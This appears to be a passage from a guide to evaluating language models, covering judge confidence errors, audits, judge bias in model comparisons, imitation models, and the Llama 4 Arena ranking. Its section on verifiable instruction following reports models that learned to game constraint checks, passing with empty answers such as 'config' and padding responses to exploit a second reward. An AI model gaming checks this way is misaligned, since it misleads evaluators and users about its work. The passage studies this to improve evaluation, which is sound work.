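Escalation can't correct a mistake that the judge makes confidently, because nobody reads that response. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this risk varies. Jev is a cheap model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. On ordinary pairs from RewardBench, 1.8% of the verdicts it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the error rate at that confidence was 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately, and 7.9% when the worse answer was.

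On 200 general responses with no reference text, Jev's verdicts about made-up content matched the human labels 53.5% of the time, yet its confidence averaged 0.91. GPT-5.4 matched 56.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96. Jev's confidence was no higher when it matched the labels than when it didn't, so no confidence threshold would have helped choose which responses people should label. Some of the labels may be wrong, but an evaluator who looked only at the confidence scores would have had no reason to check the verdicts.

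A second judge is a poor safeguard against these mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, checked how three language models had judged Jev's twelve most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

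Thresholds can also fail when the task changes. Badshah and colleagues used RewardBench to set a threshold with a 10% error limit, then applied it to harder Arena comparisons. One judge's error rate reached 20.3%, yet the threshold still accepted 97.7% of its verdicts.

### Random audits

To detect confident mistakes, an evaluator can send a random sample of the confident verdicts to people, without showing them what the judge decided. The 40 labels from the confident group in the worked example are such an audit. Suppose the judge passed all 800 responses in that group with an average confidence of 97%. About one of the 40 should be a mistake, but the raters rejected four. If the judge's confidence were accurate, four or more rejections would happen only about 3% of the time.

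The best estimate is that 10% of the confident verdicts are wrong, though the 95% interval is about 3% to 24%. Without the audit, the evaluator would have counted all 800 as acceptable. If people accepted half of the 200 unsure responses, the model would have scored 90% without the audit, instead of 82% with it.

A small audit can miss rare mistakes. If 5% of the confident verdicts are wrong, an audit of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one mistake, but if 2% are wrong, the chance is only 55%. Even if all 40 verdicts are right, the true error rate could be as high as 7%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes an audit of about 150 verdicts in which people find no mistakes.

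When an audit finds mistakes, the evaluator should look for what they have in common. If the judge confidently passes charming notes that don't ask for quiet, people can read all the notes of that kind until the judge's prompt is fixed. The evaluator should also choose a new threshold, using labels from the current task. Li and colleagues did this for two new sets of comparisons with 100 labels each, using a cautious rule that allows for the small sample. They matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but had to escalate 74% of the comparisons to it. If people had replaced GPT-6 Astra, they would have had to judge about three-quarters of the comparisons.

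The audit is worth continuing after the threshold is set because new models may make new kinds of mistakes. Since each audited response has a known chance of selection, the evaluator can also weight the audit labels and combine them with the labels on escalated responses to estimate the model's score.

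## What gaps between models show when the measures differ

Most people evaluate models to compare them. With human labels for each model, the corrections described earlier can estimate the gap between two models directly. Many published comparisons don't have those labels, so readers have to interpret gaps in raw scores, and the size of a gap or which model is ahead can depend on the measure.

### How a judge's errors change a gap

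Suppose raters accept 60% of model A's responses and 70% of model B's. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on both models will on average pass these shares:

- **Model A:** 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 66%
- **Model B:** 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 72%

The 10-point human gap shrinks to 6 points under the judge. Whenever the judge has the same error rates on both models, the gap it measures is the human gap multiplied by Youden's $J$, which is 0.60 here.

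An evaluator would need about 350 human-labelled responses per model to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but about 930 if an automatic judge labels them. The judge's labels are usually cheap enough to make up for the larger sample.

Unequal error rates are a bigger problem. Suppose model B writes short, plain notes to the neighbour and the judge is biased towards longer ones, so its sensitivity on B's responses is only 0.80. B's score becomes 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 65%, which puts A first. Any sensitivity below about 0.81 on B's responses would reverse the ranking, as would a specificity below 0.55 on A's responses.

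A reader couldn't detect the reversal from the raw scores. Correcting both scores with A's error rates wouldn't undo it, since that gives 60% for A and 58% for B.

Detecting a difference in sensitivity between 0.90 and 0.80 takes about 200 accepted responses from each model, so people must label roughly 330 of A's responses and 280 of B's. That is almost enough to compare the models on human labels alone, so the labels are better used to estimate each model's score directly.

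### The Tülu models

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) shows how far apart the measures can be. The researchers trained copies of LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, on 12 collections of instructions and responses. The copies had between 7 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers trained some copies on a mixture of datasets that people had written or assembled, and others, which they called Tülu, on the same mixture plus three datasets containing responses from OpenAI's models.

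The researchers evaluated the models in three ways. They used benchmarks with answer keys to test specific skills. They had GPT-4 compare each model's responses to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Finally, 18 researchers and students rated four models' responses to 332 of those prompts. The raters could look things up, and they marked a response as acceptable only if it answered the request, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself.

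The smallest Tülu model and the largest model without OpenAI data compare as follows:

| Measure | Tülu 7B | Human-data 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM) | 25.0 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 38.5 | 54.8 |
| Questions in 11 languages (TydiQA) | 43.5 | 58.3 |
| Programming (Codex-Eval) | 29.1 | 44.6 |
| Win rate with GPT-4 as judge | 48.6% | 43.4% |
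| Responses acceptable to raters | Fewer | More |

Only the judge ranked the small model higher. Even more surprisingly, a 13B model trained only on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, had a win rate of 70.5%, compared with 61.8% for the largest Tülu model, although the Tülu model scored 10 to 32 points higher on every benchmark in the table.

One likely reason is that GPT-4, the judge, favored long, varied responses. Across the 13B models, win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per response. Wang and colleagues also built a dummy judge that always chose the response with more unique tokens. It gave most models higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

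A model trained on Flan V2, a collection of traditional language tasks whose responses average 31 tokens, had the best factual knowledge of the 13B models but a win rate of 3.2%. Some of that low score was probably deserved, since very short replies to open-ended requests are often poor, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 was judging mostly by length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, described earlier, was a later attempt to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

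The reversal between the judge and the raters is also weaker evidence against the judge than it looks. The raters used fewer prompts and answered a different question. GPT-4 chose the better of two responses, while the raters decided whether each response was acceptable. A model whose responses are often either excellent or unusable could win on preference and lose on acceptability, even if the same careful person judged both. The raters compared some pairs of models, but never these two. The 5.2-point lead in GPT-4's judgements is also only just outside the margin of error for 805 prompts, which is about 4.9 points if the two models' results are independent. The study could have separated these explanations by asking GPT-4 whether each response to the same 332 prompts was acceptable.

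The measures agreed much better about models trained on the same data. The benchmarks, the judge and the raters all ranked the 65B Tülu model above the 7B one and below ChatGPT. This would fit with differences in style causing much of the disagreement, because models trained on the same examples tend to write alike.

### Imitation models that impressed raters

In the Tülu study, raters' acceptability scores matched the benchmark results more closely than the judge's win rates did. But human raters can make the same mistake as a judge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on large numbers of ChatGPT's responses, an approach many developers then saw as a cheap way to catch up with ChatGPT. Seventy-one crowdworkers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which.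 They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

By contrast, the 13B model's score on the Natural Questions benchmark, a set of short factual questions, fell from 20 to 15 after the imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on benchmarks for general knowledge and programming didn't improve either.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model gave an entirely wrong explanation of a machine-learning method, neatly organized as an overview followed by a list of differences.

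GPT-4 judged the same models and showed the same trends as the crowdworkers, though it preferred ChatGPT slightly more often. Agreement between a judge and raters is weak evidence of quality when both may be responding to style. Checking the facts requires experts, or at least raters with enough time to look things up.

Part of the disagreement may have come from the tests. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding prompts from the human evaluation because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, so no rater could have noticed that programming hadn't improved. The Natural Questions score counted only exact matches, which may have penalised a model that had learned to reply conversationally. Neither point explains why accuracy stayed so far below ChatGPT's.

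The study also shows that benchmark scores are easy to raise. The researchers generated 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the 13B model on those instead. Its score rose from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model had nearly caught up with ChatGPT overall.

Wang and colleagues were less pessimistic about learning from other models' responses. Also training their 13B model on the OpenAI data raised its programming score from 25.0 to 35.9, and they argue that imitation can bring real improvements if the data cover a wide enough range of skills. These models are all obsolete, but people still compare models by how much raters and judges like their responses, and fluent wrong answers are still hard to spot.

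### Meeting constraints without doing the task

Code checks aren't affected by an authoritative tone, but they don't measure whether a response does the task. To measure how much this matters for current models, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, ran frontier models on IFBench, where code tests whether responses meet unfamiliar constraints. They also had three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

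Models that met more constraints tended to answer the request less well. All the models compared scored highly when the researchers removed the constraints, so the difficulty of the requests doesn't explain this. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of the answers, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores. On one prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that scored 9.33 for quality without a constraint. When told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the code check but scored 2.00 for quality.

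A ranking based only on IFBench can therefore favour models that meet the constraint at the expense of the answer. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation website, measures instruction following with IFBench's constraint score alone.

#### Training on the checks

Training experiments give more direct evidence of the cause. Yoon and colleagues trained five set-ups of small open models, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with code checks as the reward. On IFBench, the average share of prompts whose constraints were all met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Average quality, this time scored by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

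Quality fell by 1.26 points on average even on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so there was no gain in compliance that might justify the loss. On prompts where the model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points. One user asked what a piece of code did and required that no word appear more than five times. The original model passed with three useful sentences. After training, the model still passed, but its answer was just "config".

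The damage extended to other tests. ComplexBench scores responses against written criteria, with separate categories for format and usefulness. For the 8B model, training raised the format score from 51.4 to 55.4 and lowered the usefulness score from 58.9 to 50.0. Format is the category closest to the checks used in training, so this is a typical sign of a model that has learned to score well on a measure at the expense of the quality it was meant to represent.

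The researchers changed the reward to see whether the loss was avoidable. Before training, they had each model answer every prompt with and without its constraints, and calculated the probability it assigned to each answer given only the request. During training, a response that met at least one constraint earned a small bonus if its probability lay between those of the two answers. A response with a probability above both earned nothing, because very predictable text is often repetition. With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59.

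The upper limit was necessary. Without it, the bonus simply increased with probability, and the smallest model exploited the second measure as well. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repeated, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

#### Whether people would agree

Model judges gave all of these quality scores, as well as the AlpacaEval score that fell after similar training in Pyatkin and colleagues' earlier experiment. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They prompted the judges to reward depth, and the smallest model's responses shrank from 485 to 152 tokens after training on code checks, so a preference for longer responses could have exaggerated the drop. If a judge saw the request without the constraint, it might also have marked down oddities that the constraint required.

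Still, few people would accept "config" as an explanation, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In blind comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, the models trained with the modified reward had a 78% win rate over those trained on code checks alone, counting ties as half. If people had a similar preference, 100 human comparisons would be enough to show it clearly, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

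### Llama 4 on Arena

Tuning a model to human votes can also produce a misleading rank. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced several models, including Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. The announcement said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (now Arena), where that version ranked second.

The version on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Meta had labelled it "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the public model. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta described the ranked version in its fine print as "optimized for conversationality".

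Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to test the public version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the comparisons showed long, heavily formatted responses with many emoticons. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd.

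In *Mark Zuckerberg*, Patel later asked Meta's chief executive about the model's rank, which was by then 35th. Zuckerberg said that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top", but that the released model had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for benchmarks of this kind had led Meta astray. This explanation suits Meta because it makes the low rank look like a choice, but it is also a developer's admission that tuning can produce a high rank.

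#### What explains the difference

Both ranks could be accurate because they belong to different models. The error was to treat one model's score as evidence about the other. The 2,000 comparisons contained no sign of careless voting or a miscount by Arena.

Style as Arena measures it explains only part of the difference. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, still far above 32nd. The remaining gap could reflect better answers or aspects of style that the adjustment doesn't cover, such as a chatty tone or emoticons. These comparisons are rough because the leaderboard kept changing, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often tiny.

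Luck probably contributed little. In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena estimated that choosing the best of 50 privately tested versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points. On Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of decisive votes. The estimate assumes the versions are equally good, so it leaves out the benefit of tuning each new version to what voters liked about the last.

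Other tests ranked the public version differently again, and its results were too uneven for any single rank to summarise. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven tests, just behind GPT-4o's 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On questions about long stories of around 120,000 tokens, it got 28.1% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%.

#### What Arena changed

LMArena (2025) published a policy on 27 May that addressed private testing more than the Llama 4 problem. If a lab had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July.

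By 30 April 2026, the rules covered the Llama 4 case directly. A lab that wants a score at launch for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the model it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public one. The preliminary label now applies regardless of how many versions a lab has tested, but Arena no longer promises to publish all the votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, keeps the identical-model rule and also requires the model to be available globally.

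These rules make it much more likely that a score belongs to the model people can use, but they don't stop a lab from tuning that model to Arena voters' preferences. If Meta had released the experimental version, its high rank would have been within the rules, and users would still have needed other tests to find out whether it was better at their work.

### Working out why measures disagree

The same disagreement can have several causes, and each calls for a different test:

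| Pattern | Likely cause | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The two gaps differ, but one comes from a small sample | Too few labels | Score the same responses with both measures, then collect more labels |
| A model does well with judges or hurried raters and badly on factual checks | Style | Put both models' responses into the same style and score them again |
| A model leads on one well-known test but not on similar ones | Tuning to the measure | Write new prompts of the same kind |
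| The leading model depends on the type of request, whoever scores it | Uneven skills | Compare the models separately on each type |

Before any of these tests, the evaluator should confirm that both measures used the same version of the model and read its answers correctly. When Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a reply to multiple-choice questions, its index score for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model released with Maverick, rose from 36 to 43, although the model had not changed.

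#### Too few labels

Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 responses from each model and puts B 6 points ahead, while raters have labelled 100 from each and put A 2 points ahead. The raters' gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is consistent with anything from a 15-point lead for A to an 11-point lead for B, and the judge and the raters may not actually disagree. If B's true lead were 3 points, raters labelling 100 responses from each model would put A ahead about a third of the time.

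The easiest next step is to check the judge's ratings of the 200 responses that people labelled. If the judge also rates A higher on those, the sample is probably unusual, and labelling more prompts should bring the measures into agreement. If the judge rates B higher, the judge and the people disagree about the same text, and reading the responses on which they differ will be more useful.

#### Style

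To test for style effects, an evaluator can have a language model rewrite both models' responses at the same length and in the same plain format, then repeat the comparison. If model A wins 60% of comparisons with the original responses but only 51% with the rewritten ones, most of its lead came from presentation. If it still wins 60%, its content is probably better. Someone has to check a sample of the rewrites, because the rewriting model may correct a mistake or drop a useful detail.

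Raters and judges may both like a style that hides errors, as they did with the imitation models, so it also helps to have experts check the facts in perhaps 100 responses from each model. If the more popular model makes more mistakes, the evaluator should report both results. Its style may still be an advantage in tasks that involve few facts, such as writing a birthday message.

#### Tuning or uneven skills

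A model may do well on one kind of test because it has a real strength there or because its developer trained it on that test, and the score alone does not show which. Testing the model on new prompts of the same kind can separate the two, since its score should fall if it had only memorised the test.

Testing on new prompts won't catch every kind of tuning. The models that Yoon and colleagues trained improved on constraints they hadn't seen, so their skill at meeting constraints was real, but they had stopped answering the question. To catch this, the evaluator has to score the request and the constraints separately on the same responses. It is better still to compare versions of a model from before and after a stage of training, if the developer has published both, because this removes most other differences between models. Yoon and colleagues did this with three pairs of models from the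 open OLMo 3 family. In every pair, the version with extra reinforcement learning met more constraints but had lower quality scores.

If a model really is better at some types of request, the overall ranking depends on the mix of requests. Suppose raters accept 80% of model A's explanations and 50% of its personal messages, but 65% of both from model B. A wins by 74% to 65% on a test that is four-fifths explanations, while B wins by 65% to 56% on one that is four-fifths messages. Even a perfect scorer would produce these two rankings. More labels won't settle which model is better overall, so the evaluator should report the results for each type and let readers weight them by what they plan to ask.
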